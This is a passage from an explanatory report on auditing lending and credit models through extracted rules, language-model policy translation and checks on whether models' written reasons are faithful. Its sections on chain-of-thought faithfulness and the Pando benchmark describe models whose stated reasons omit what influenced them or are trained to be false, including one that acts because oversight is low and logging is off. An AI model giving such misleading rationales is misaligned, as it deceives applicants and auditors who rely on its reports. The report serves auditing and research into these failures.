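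Agreement with CIU rose more, from 0.444 to 0.684, which is unsurprising because DEXiRE-EVO was rewarded for that agreement and the older method was not. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes comparing two models' rankings of the inputs to check whether they reach their outputs in similar ways, which fidelity alone cannot show. But two models can use the same inputs and combine them differently, like the "or" and "and" models that received identical SHAP scores.

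One of the printed rule sets, with a fidelity of 0.853, is short enough to restate in full. It predicts default in either of these cases:

- the firm is at least 9 but under 41 years old, and its accumulated losses exceed 8 per cent of its assets;
- the firm is at least 9 years old, and its yearly cash flow is at most 2 per cent of its assets.

Fabbretti and colleagues read this as a sensible description of financial weakness. They explain the age limit by saying that unusual ratios are common in young firms and a clearer warning sign in older ones. That may be right, but the rule set also clears every firm under nine years old, however bad its accounts. A credit officer would not accept that as a lending policy without finding out whether young firms in the data really default so rarely, or whether the pattern comes from how firms were selected for the sample. XGBoost may well treat young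 firms less crudely, since the rules do not always match its predictions.

Fabbretti and colleagues don't report how well the extracted rules predict real defaults, or compare them with rules evolved directly on those defaults. Their test data contain about 670 firms that defaulted, enough to do both. Until someone runs that comparison, the study supports using the rules to form questions about XGBoost, such as why age matters so much, but not to decide which companies get credit.

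## When the decisions come from a language model

The models in the loan example so far have worked from columns of numbers. A *language model*, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, can also read Ben's covering letter and the lender's policy manual, then return a decision with a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons may have little to do with how the model reached the decision, even though they read like a loan officer's and a lender may be tempted to file them as the audit record.

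A lender can avoid depending on that paragraph by using the language model to help produce explicit rules. The model can translate a written policy into rules, make decisions on sample cases for an extractor to imitate, or suggest rules for the lender to test on past loans.

### Translating a written policy

If the policy is already written in prose, the language model only has to translate it into rules. A *rule engine*, software that runs rules exactly as written, then makes the decisions, so the same inputs always lead to the same answer.

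Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, tested this kind of translation on Dutch environmental law. The Dutch government runs a permit website on DMN models that experts wrote by hand, which gave Graus 95 official models for comparison. The procedure for each was:

1. Give the language model GPT-5.1 the relevant articles of the law, plus one worked example from elsewhere in the same collection.
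2. In some runs, add a list of the inputs and outputs that the finished model must have, or labels showing who does what to whom in the legal text.
3. Have GPT-5.1 write the decision tables.
4. Run the generated and official tables on every combination of inputs, and count how often they agree.

The list of inputs and outputs made the generated models structurally much closer to the official ones, and adding the labels made little further difference. Step 4 was practical for 58 models, with a total of 13,080 combinations. Average agreement was 51 per cent with the list alone and 53 per cent with the labels added. For models with only yes-or-no outputs, agreement was about 60 per cent, where random guessing would average 50 per cent.

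Results varied widely around the averages. Graus made five attempts at each of the 58 models, and for a third of the models at least one attempt matched the official version on every input. A firm translating its own policy has no official version, so it could not tell which attempt was correct. It could run all five on the same inputs and send the disagreements to an expert, but this would miss any misreading that all five share.

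The test was harsh in some ways. It counted rare combinations as heavily as common ones, and 17 of the 58 official models had an input that is always false in practice. Graus also switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models have come out since. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may still be hard to spot. One generated model, for wind-turbine noise, had nearly the same layout as the official version but matched its output on only 30 per cent of inputs. Another, for alarm systems, had two decision tables instead of the official nine but matched on every input, so a reviewer who approves a table because it resembles the policy could easily approve the wrong one.

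Amazon sells a service that relies on a similar translation, described in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a guide from its cloud division, AWS. A customer uploads a policy document, a language model turns it into variables and logical rules, and the customer tests the rules and saves a fixed version. When a chatbot drafts an answer such as "Ana qualifies for this loan", a language model translates the draft into values for the variables, and the service uses formal logic to check them against the rules. It reports contradictions but does not block the answer. The service also produces a "fidelity report", where fidelity means how well the rules match the source document, not how often they agree with a model. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced links from the generated rules and variables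 to the original text, so a policy owner can check the translation against familiar wording.

Rule engines can also work with *agents*, language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling other programs. An agent can collect Ana's details, pass them to a DMN engine, which makes the decision, and then tell her the result. Porcelli (2026), in *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, recommends combining agents with DMN so that business managers own the decision logic and engineers look after the system around it. *DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025) describes a weaker arrangement, in which the language model reads the decision table itself and works out which row applies. No engine enforces the table in this arrangement, so a correct table in the prompt does not prove that the model followed it.

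An engine's log proves that the decision followed the rules, but not that the rules match the policy, that the policy is good, or that the engine received the right values.

### Reading free text into fields

Suppose Ana writes that she has worked at a hospital for three years, the last eight months as permanent staff. The language model could extract either three years or eight months as her time in her present job. The engine will apply rule 3 correctly to either number, approving her with one and refusing her with the other, and neither log will show anything wrong.

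In a starker example from AWS, a student claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may mark the claim as valid. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* calls variable descriptions the main factor in translation accuracy and recommends stating each variable's meaning, units, synonyms and boundary conditions. For Ana, the description would have to specify whether agency work counts.

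Small error rates in each field add up to a larger error rate per application. If the model reads each of the lender's three inputs correctly 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right for about 94 per cent of applicants. Out of 100,000 applications, about 5,900 would reach the engine with at least one wrong value, although not all of these errors would change the decision.

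*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a Chinese tourism company uses to price group orders under more than 1,000 policies. A language model turns each policy into a tree in which every path ends in one price. Software checks the tree for missing fields, implausible prices and contradictory rules, and staff can correct it before publication. Orders usually arrive as screenshots of chats. A language model extracts the details, and software narrows down the applicable trees. The language model then picks a path and points to the supporting words, and software calculates the total.

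Staff had to edit the list of services in 48 per cent of 3,842 screenshot orders, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to customers leaving things out or changing their plans. They measured pricing accuracy on 1,349 orders that needed no such edits and whose dates and group sizes matched the records. Even on this easier third of the orders, the system chose the right unit price for only 85.2 per cent of items. Some errors came from garbled text, and others from discounts that depend on evidence missing from the order, such as a military ID.

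They also report zero "fatal numeric errors". The design nearly guarantees this, because the language model never does arithmetic and can only choose among prices already in the tree. But it can still choose the wrong price, and the customer is then overcharged or undercharged even though the arithmetic is correct. The more useful feature is that staff can see which path the model chose and switch it with one click.

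*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) breaks the reading into narrower questions. The method first gives a small language model the whole policy as one question, runs it on labelled cases and traces each mistake. It then splits or rewords questions, and moves counting and thresholds into ordinary code. A stronger model writes new cases where the program is likely to depart from the policy, a teacher model labels them, and the cycle repeats.

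On four policy-checking tasks with 163 to 371 cases each, the resulting programs had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared. Their answers also barely changed across repeated runs, while large reasoning models reversed a substantial share of theirs. For each decision, the program records every question, the exact text it concerned and the answer. An auditor can find the answer that led to a refusal and check it against the text, but cannot see how the small model reached it. If the teacher model misunderstands a clause, the program may learn the same mistake.

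### Learning rules from a language model's decisions

A lender with no usable written policy might like the decisions that a language model makes on applications, but want rules to make them in future. It can treat the language model as the opaque model and extract rules from its answers:

1. Submit each application several times and record "approve" or "refuse".
2. Keep the majority answer, and set aside cases where the answers are split.
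3. Fit a tree or rule list to the remaining answers, using a query-only extractor.
4. Measure fidelity on new applications, including the ones with split answers.

The repetition in step 1 is necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If it refuses Ben nine times out of ten, a single query has a 10 per cent chance of giving the less common answer, while the majority of five independent queries has less than a 1 per cent chance.

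*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) builds the tree while the system is running. The tree replaces a language model (the teacher) that chooses how to recover from faults. To illustrate with loans, suppose the tree's first rule is "missed a payment, refuse", based on Ben. The teacher then approves someone who missed a payment but has low debt. The method compares the two applicants, finds the first input on which they differ and splits the rule on that input. It uses a rule only after the teacher has confirmed it in more than one episode, and sends all other cases to the teacher.

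The order of the inputs matters. If the two applicants also differ in job tenure, and the tree checks tenure before debt, it will split on tenure even if the teacher's decisions depended only on debt. Later contradictions may correct the rule, but until then the printed tree shows the wrong reason.

A few answers from a model reveal much more about a simple hidden rule than a complex one. For their benchmark *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to follow known decision trees over ten inputs. They then generated small trees consistent with ten of a model's yes-or-no answers and used a vote among those trees to predict its other answers. The vote was right 97 per cent of the time when the rule used one input, 87 per cent with two, 66 per cent with three and 58 per cent with four. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, since each rule gave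 "yes" and "no" about equally often. A lender can run thousands of queries, but a real language model may use far more than four inputs.

A language model's decisions may also depend on something that no column records, such as the tone of a covering letter. A tree over missed payments, debt and tenure cannot reproduce that, so the affected decisions will look like noise. The lender should read the applications on which the tree and the language model disagree before dismissing the differences as random. Even a tree that matches every decision does not show whether the decisions were good, because it is fitted to the language model's answers about who should get a loan and not to records of who repaid.

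### Testing rules that a language model suggests

Loan records can provide a check against actual repayment, which a teacher model's answers lack. The lender describes the columns in its records to a language model and asks for candidate rules as code. It discards any rules that fail to run and keeps those that predict repayment well enough on past loans. It can then give the results to the language model and ask for improvements.

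*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) used this approach to predict which company founders would succeed. One suggested rule selects founders who attended a top-50 university and had previously sold a company or taken one public. When the researchers asked for 30 rules at a time, about 19 (63 per cent) passed validation. Asking for 50 raised that number only to 20 (40 per cent).

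*LLM-AR* (2025) calculates the share of founders matching each rule who succeeded, using a sample of up to 1,000 past founders. It flags rules with too few matches, then prompts the language model to revise the probabilities, drop weak rules and consider patterns that a conventional data-mining algorithm found. This keeps the language model from inventing a probability, although a rate based on a handful of people would still be unreliable.

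The evidence that language models suggest better rules than ordinary algorithms is promising but mixed. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) tests this by keeping the learning procedure fixed and changing only whether a language model or an ordinary algorithm proposes the rules. Its method, CLIPPER, beat the conventional version at eight of nine training sizes when the language model was given statistics from the full data as hints. It did substantially worse without those hints, so part of its success comes from data analysis. The paper also tested RuleChef, another system in which a language model writes rules, and found that its rules covered only about half of the test queries.

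In *SR-Fraud* (2026), a language model proposes new payment-fraud rules every week. Only 0.6 per cent of the training payments were fraudulent, and an ordinary CART tree found no group with an unusually high fraud rate. The language model's rules scored best of the methods tested, both for catching fraud without too many false alarms and for the amount of money caught. The study reports these scores as point estimates, so some of the lead could be due to chance.

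A data test also lets some bad rules through. Suppose the language model proposes 30 useless rules a week, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. On average, 78 will pass in a year. The lender needs a stricter threshold as the number of attempts grows, and a final set of loans that was never used for feedback. If the lender tests on a public dataset, the language model's training data may have included the answers.

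Testing a rule on data doesn't show why the model suggested it or whether it is fair. A rule about attending a famous university could predict repayment and still exclude people mainly because of their parents' income. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), in which a language model suggests conditions and a statistical method arranges them into a tree, warns that the tree inherits any biases in the language model. An auditor can at least read the rule and count the people it excludes.

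### Whether the model mentions what influenced it

If the lender lets the language model decide directly, the only possible audit record left is what the model writes about its decision. This may be a *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, or an explanation it gives afterwards. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) separates checking a decision from checking its explanation. A refusal can comply with the lender's policy even when the refusal letter gives a reason that played no part in the decision.

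In one test published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their written explanations gave other reasons for the choice.

Later models, called reasoning models, learn through trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested some of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers put a hint about the answer into the prompt. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning often didn't mention it.

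Chua and Evans ran a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), using seven kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 mentioned it between 0 and 59 per cent of the time, depending on the cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, never exceeded 7 per cent. For the cue that R1 mentioned most, the answer had changed in only 63 per cent of the cases where R1 mentioned it. A rationale can therefore omit a factor that affected the answer or name one that made no difference, and both errors are relevant to an audit.

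### Whether a model can report its own weights

These tests measure what models mention, whereas *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested what models can report when asked. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as between apartments or loans. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each feature of the options. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

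They then estimated the weights each model used from 50 new choices per character, and asked the model to state its weights. The correlation between the stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions that had not learned the characters' preferences scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

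The training also improved reports of preferences that the researchers had not planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This is good evidence that the reports contain information about how the models choose. But a correlation of 0.75 means the stated weights account for only about 56 per cent of the variation in the estimated ones. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the reports come from introspection or whether learning the preferences taught the models matching descriptions.

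Even perfectly reported weights would describe only a weighted sum, so they could not distinguish the "or" model from the "and" model, which differ in how they combine the two marks. To grade the reports, the researchers first had to estimate the weights from the models' choices. A lender that can query its own model can make the same estimate and use it directly instead of relying on the model's report.

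### Pando: auditing models that give false reasons

A lender may suspect that a model's stated reasons are false and examine its internals. It is harder to tell how much this adds to what an auditor could have learned by asking the model. If the model's stated reasons are true, a tool that reads its internals may seem to work only because asking would have produced the same answer.

Zhong and colleagues designed *Pando* to separate the two. They trained 720 copies of a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, each on a random decision tree that used one to four of ten inputs. The copies decided whether to buy a car, watch a film or flag a request as a policy violation. A third of them learned only the answers, a third also learned to give the true reasons, and a third learned to give false reasons, which never named an input that the real rule used. One of these last copies might flag a request because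 oversight is low and logging is off, but say it did so because the user was unauthorised.

The audit then worked as follows:

1. Take ten random cases with the copy's answers.
2. Add one further source of information, such as the copy's stated reasons or the output of a tool that reads its internals.
3. Have GPT-5.1 infer the rule from this material.
4. Have GPT-4.1 apply the inferred rule to 90 other cases, and count how often it predicts the copy's answer.

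Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what the tool can add. Suppose an auditor has the ten cases with their answers and the stated reasons, and has to predict the copy's answer to a new case. Let $A_0$ be the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from this material, and $A_1$ the best it could reach with the tool's output as well. Then

$$0\le A_1-A_0\le\sqrt{I/2}.$$

The term $I$ is the information about the answer that the tool's output adds to what the auditor already knows. The left inequality holds because a predictor can ignore the tool. For the right inequality, let $\eta$ be the probability of "yes" given what the auditor knows. The best guess is correct with probability $\tfrac12+|\eta-\tfrac12|$, so if the tool changes $\eta$ to $\eta'$, average accuracy can rise by at most the average of $|\eta'-\eta|$. Pinsker's inequality bounds that average by $\sqrt{I/2}$.

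If the stated reasons already give the whole rule, $I$ is zero and the tool cannot improve the best prediction. When $I$ is 0.005 nats (units of information), the gain is at most 5 percentage points. From 0.5 nats upwards, the bound rules nothing out, because it allows a gain of 50 points or more and no tool could add more than 50 to a yes-or-no prediction. The bound also applies only to an ideal predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not, so a tool might still help it notice something already in the ten answers.

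The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly. The 90 per cent margins of error are about 2 points.

| Added to the ten answers | Copies trained without reasons | Copies giving true reasons | Copies giving false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
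| circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| vote among small trees, without GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input, and relevance patching refines this idea. Both helped whether or not what the copy said was true. Circuit tracing, which maps the internal steps leading to an answer, helped no more than the ten answers alone, and neither did two other popular families of tools. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools' results depended mostly on which input was being examined, and hardly at all on whether the rule used it.

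The last row weakens the case for examining a model's internals. The vote among small trees doesn't use the copy's internals, yet it does nearly as well as relevance patching on the copies with false reasons. But the vote has an advantage because it starts from the fact that the hidden rule is a small tree. GPT-5.1 had to guess this, and no auditor would know it about a real model.

Relevance patching has a clearer lead in finding which inputs the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues measure this with F1, which combines the share of named inputs that the rule uses with the share of the rule's inputs that are named. On copies trained without reasons, relevance patching scored 78 per cent, compared with 68 for the vote among trees and 62 for GPT-5.1 given only the ten answers. For a refusal letter, this score matters more than predictive accuracy because the letter must name the right factors.

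True reasons raised accuracy only to 82 per cent. Each reason describes one path through a tree that may have 15 splits, and the researchers cut the text off after ten tokens (words or parts of words), too few for a reason with several conditions. False reasons lowered accuracy by only 2 points, probably because GPT-5.1 could compare them with ten real decisions. Ben cannot make that comparison because he sees only his own letter.

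The copies are small and their rules are artificial, so these percentages do not carry over to a large model reading loan applications. Zhong and colleagues argue that the real task is likely to be harder. They also had an AI agent try 78 ways of improving the audit over about 25 hours, but it gained only 1 to 2 points of accuracy over relevance patching.

### Tests on newer models

Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because the hints mislead newer models less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from datasets about real people, with tasks such as predicting a person's income or response to a bank's marketing. The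 two cases in a pair usually differ in one or two inputs. Other language models saw the first case and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first.

The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

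If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 10/30, or 33 per cent. Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also help human readers, though how much depends strongly on how the researchers construct the second case.

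Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Google's Gemma 3. They take the difference, which is statistically solid, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the unrelated model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. These explanations are useful mostly because they show good sense about the case, which any capable model can supply without information about how the decision was made.

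Some explanations were misleading. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all the predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A lender that relied on a stated principle like this one could miss a difference in treatment by sex. On the income data, however, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, while changing their education or occupation did.

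*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one sentence at a time from a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer for fewer than 18 per cent of the sentences. Reasoning models trained by trial and error depended more on what they wrote. The paper calls the rest of the sentences "decorative", which goes too far. If an applicant has two marks against them and either is enough for refusal, removing one reason leaves the decision unchanged, although both reasons are true.

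A more practical test is to ask the model which changes would reverse its answer, then make them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size came with a 12-point rise in the share of suggested changes that worked. This suggests that a lender should test the exact model it uses and not rely on results from a smaller one.

Developers' own disclosures do not fill the gap. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a review from November, found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure different things.

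### When a written rationale is evidence

A language model's written output is good evidence of why a decision was made when the decision depends on that output. If the model writes "time in present job: 8 months" and a rule engine uses that value to refuse Ana, the value is part of the cause of the refusal. Ana can dispute it, and the lender can correct it and rerun the rule. A chain of thought that comes before an answer is not necessarily part of its cause, because the model may reach the same answer without it.

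A rationale is also evidence when it makes a prediction that the lender has tested. Suppose a language model refuses Ben and blames his debt. The lender runs three versions of his application 50 times each:

| Version of Ben's application | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| as submitted | 47 |
| debt cut from 45% to 30% of income | 45 |
| missed payment removed | 6 |

The model's stated reason was the debt, but reducing the debt hardly changes the decision, while removing the missed payment usually reverses it, so the stated reason fails the test. This is the same rerun test used for feature attributions, except that the lender has to run each version of the application several times because the model's answers vary.

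If a language model's rationale for a loan decision mentions a forbidden factor, such as the applicant's religion, that is enough reason for the lender to investigate. But rationales often omit factors that influenced the decision, so religion may have mattered even if the rationale doesn't mention it. To test for this, the lender has to change the religion in the application, keep everything else the same and compare the decisions.

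Without such a test, a fluent explanation is only plausible. Its quality is not evidence that it is true, because another language model could have written one nearly as helpful without access to the model that made the decision.

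## Measuring whether the extracted rules keep decision quality

Whether the rules come from an extractor, an evolutionary search or a language model, the lender has to check if using them makes its decisions worse. Fidelity is the easiest measure to get because it needs no repayment records. It limits how far the rules' accuracy can fall below the model's, but for rare outcomes such as default, that limit is too loose to help.

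### From fidelity to accuracy

If the rules are wrong about a borrower, either they disagree with the model, or they agree with it and the model is wrong too. So on any set of cases,

$$\text{error rate of the rules}\le\text{error rate of the model}+\text{rate of disagreement}.$$

The rate at which the rules disagree with the model is 1 minus fidelity. If the model errs on 28 per cent of borrowers and the rules disagree with it on 3 per cent, the rules err on at most 31 per cent. *Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021) proves a related bound for numerical predictions, where errors vary in size.

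With only two possible answers, every disagreement makes one side right and the other wrong. Let $a$ be the share of all cases in which the two disagree and the model is right, and $b$ the share in which they disagree and the rules are right. Then

$$e_R=e_N+a-b,\qquad a+b=1-\text{fidelity},$$

where $e_R$ and $e_N$ are the error rates of the rules and the model. The rules beat the model whenever $b$ is larger than $a$.

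In Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease results, the network erred on 15.5 per cent of patients and the extracted tree disagreed with it on 5.9 per cent. The tree's error could therefore have been as high as 21.4 per cent, but it was 18.2 per cent. The tree was wrong where the network was right for 4.3 per cent of patients ($a$), and right where the network was wrong for 1.6 per cent ($b$), so about a quarter of the disagreements corrected a mistake by the network. Extracted rules sometimes even outperform the network, as in Kodavanti and colleagues' medical tests, where rules that imitated a network predicted extreme cases more accurately than the network did.

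Both terms of the bound must be measured on the same cases. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity relative to a stated distribution of inputs, which can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. A lender that measures fidelity on invented applicants therefore can't add the disagreement rate to the model's error rate on real applicants.

### An example with 100,000 firms

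Suppose a bank scores 100,000 firms, of which 1,420 (1.42 per cent) will default within a year. Its model flags 90 per cent of the defaulters (its sensitivity) and passes 90 per cent of the healthy firms (its specificity). The model therefore flags 1,278 defaulters and 9,858 healthy firms, about 11,100 in total.

The bank extracts rules that match the model on 85.6 per cent of the firms it flags and 85.6 per cent of the firms it passes. The rules flag about 22,300 firms, twice as many as the model. The model also flags about 9,500 of these and passes the other 12,800 or so.

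These figures give almost no information about how many defaulters the rules catch. The rules pass about 1,600 firms that the model flagged, which could include anywhere from none to all of the 1,278 defaulters it caught. The rules also flag 12,800 firms that the model passed, and these could include any number of the 142 defaulters it missed.

| | Defaulters caught | Healthy firms flagged | Balanced accuracy |
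|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1,278 | 9,858 | 0.900 |
| Rules, worst case | 0 | 22,329 | 0.387 |
| Rules, if disagreements are unrelated to default | 1,114 | 21,215 | 0.785 |
| Rules, best case | 1,420 | 20,909 | 0.894 |

The error bound holds in every row, but it only limits the rules' errors to 24.4 per cent of firms, whereas flagging no firms would be wrong for 1.42 per cent.

The rules look even worse against the model once the costs of errors are counted. In the best case, the rules catch 142 more defaulters than the model but also flag 11,051 more healthy firms. If every flagged firm is refused a loan, the rules are worth more than the model only if a missed default costs at least 78 times as much as refusing a healthy firm. In the earlier loan example, a missed default costs $5,000 and refusing a healthy firm costs $600, a ratio of about 8. At that ratio, using the model is slightly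 better than lending to everyone, but using the rules is worse, even in their best case.

This example assumes that the two rates are equal. It takes its default rate and overall scores from the Italian company study, but Fabbretti and colleagues report both scores only as averages of the two rates. Other pairs of rates with the same average give very different results. Rules that match 95 per cent of the flags and 76.2 per cent of the passes would flag about 31,700 firms, while rules with those rates reversed would flag about 12,900.

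The error bound also holds within a group. The share of defaulters that the rules miss is at most the share that the model misses plus the share on which the rules and the model disagree. But to measure that disagreement, the bank has to know which firms defaulted, and it can then count how many of them the rules catch, so rules that will make decisions need to be scored on outcomes.

### What a disagreement costs when the rules explain, and when they decide

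When the rules and the model disagree, the consequences for the bank depend on whether the rules explain the model's decisions or replace them.

If the bank keeps the model but takes its refusal reasons from the rules, it will give false reasons to the roughly 1,600 firms that the model refuses and the rules would pass, because no rule supports those refusals. Some of the 9,500 firms that both would refuse may also get a false reason, as Ben did when the rules matched the model's decision for a different reason. At least 14.4 per cent of the refused firms therefore get a false reason, and fidelity sets no upper limit on that share. The bank also lends to 12,800 firms that the rules would refuse, so an auditor who reads the rules as the bank's policy will be wrong about those firms.

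If the bank retires the model and makes decisions using only the rules, the faithfulness problem disappears, and the bank can name the rule that each refused firm matched. The bank then has to decide whether it can accept refusing perhaps 21,200 healthy firms instead of 9,900.

State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, give an example of how the reason depends on which model decides. REASONX is a tool that answers questions about decision trees, such as what would have to change for a different result. They fitted two trees, each three levels deep, to American census data, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One tree learned from the recorded incomes, and the other was a surrogate for an XGBoost model, which it matched in 92.1 per cent of cases. Both correctly classified the same person as a high earner:

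| Tree | Reason given | Capital gains at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on recorded incomes | capital gains over 7,055.5 and age over 20 | 5,119 |
| Surrogate for XGBoost | capital gains over 7,073.5 and education level at most 12.5 | 4,243.5 |

The first tree's reason uses age and the second's uses education, and each is true of its own tree. If the first tree makes the decision, age and capital gains are the reason. If XGBoost makes it, the second tree is better evidence, but its 92.1 per cent fidelity doesn't show that XGBoost used education for this person. The education condition is also odd, because it makes limited education part of the reason for a high income. It probably appears only because the tree happened to split there.

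State and colleagues check individual rules as well as overall fidelity. When REASONX produces a rule for what would change the answer, it can draw 10,000 points from the region the rule describes and run the opaque model on them. For one rule from the surrogate, XGBoost's predictions matched the rule on 99.8 per cent of the points. This check is useful, but it samples the region evenly, and real people are not evenly distributed across it.

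Requiring more reliable reasons also leaves more people without one. With three levels, REASONX returned a reason for 81 of 100 test cases when State and colleagues required 80 per cent confidence, and for 70 when they required 95 per cent. With five levels, those counts rose to 92 and 76, but the reasons lengthened from three conditions to about four.

Across four credit datasets, the fidelity of three-level surrogates ranged from 76.7 to 98.3 per cent. The highest figure comes from the Give Me Some Credit dataset, in which only about 7 per cent of borrowers had serious trouble repaying. An opaque model may flag very few borrowers in that dataset, in which case a rule that approves everyone would have nearly the same fidelity.

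### Planning the test

As in the gap test, the lender should keep its most recent loans for the final comparison. Fabbretti and colleagues kept each firm's records together, which prevents one kind of leakage, but their training and test data both span 2015 to 2024. Their results therefore don't show how the model or the rules would perform in a year outside the training data. A lender could train on loans up to 2023, choose among candidate rule sets using 2024 loans, and use 2025 loans only once, for the final comparison.

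On that final set, the lender counts missed defaults and wrongly refused applicants and assigns them the same costs as in the gap test. If the model was already in use, the lender approved the applicants whom only the rules would refuse and knows whether they repaid, but it turned away those whom only the rules would approve and has no outcomes for them. The test can therefore measure what the extra refusals cost, but not what the extra approvals cost, unless the lender approves a small random sample of the applicants whom only the rules would approve.

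Rules with 95 per cent fidelity could disagree with the model about every member of a customer subgroup that makes up 5 per cent of applicants. The lender therefore needs both error counts for each group it has a legal or commercial reason to examine, and for regions, products and new customers. It can also find out which rules cause the disagreements. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) measures disagreement for each rule by counting the cases that satisfy the rule's conditions but get a different answer from the model.

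Rare cases need their own sample, because a random one contains too few of them. Suppose the lender checks $n$ random cases and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the lender finds no disagreements in $n$ cases, it can be 95 per cent confident that the disagreement rate is at most about $3/n$. After 3,000 cases with no disagreements, the rate could still be 0.1 per cent, or 100 firms in 100,000. If the lender finds one disagreement, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$. These limits hold only if the cases are a random sample of the kind the rules will face and nobody used them to adjust the rules.

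To show that the rules disagree with the model about at most 1 per cent of defaulters, the bank needs to check 300 defaulters and find no disagreements. A random sample of firms would have to include about 21,000 to contain that many defaulters, so it is easier to draw 300 at random from the list of past defaulters. The same arithmetic applies to any small group. If the bank checks 60 customers and finds no disagreements, it can rule out only disagreement rates above 5 per cent.

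### Letting the rules decide only some cases

Much of the loss in quality may come from a minority of hard cases. If so, the lender can let rules decide the clear cases and send the rest to the model or to a person. Pan, Wang and Hara paired rule lists with opaque models in this way in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020). They order the rules from most to least accurate, so a user can stop after any rule and leave the remaining cases to the model.

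One of their rule lists predicts delinquency from a survey of about 4,000 young people. The last column of the table follows from the others:

| Rules in use | Coverage | Accuracy of the newest rule | Model's accuracy on the same cases | Total accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | none |
| 2 | 90.3% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 97.1% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.6 points |
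| 4 | 99.7% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 1.1 points |

The first rule decides five cases in six without any loss of accuracy. The fourth decides only 2.6 per cent of cases but causes over two-fifths of the total loss. The first rule predicts "no delinquency" for everyone it covers, so all its errors are young people who did offend. A similar rule for loans would approve every defaulter it covered. The lender has to check both the number and the kind of errors among the "clear" cases.

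Pan and colleagues let the user choose between the rule and the model for each case. They also asked 154 people, mostly students, when they would prefer the rule. About 80 per cent would accept losing up to 4 per cent of the model's accuracy, but roughly another 20 per cent no longer preferred the rule when the loss reached 5 per cent. A lender should fix the stopping point in advance rather than let its staff choose between the rule and the model, because a loan officer with two answers can pick the one that suits them.

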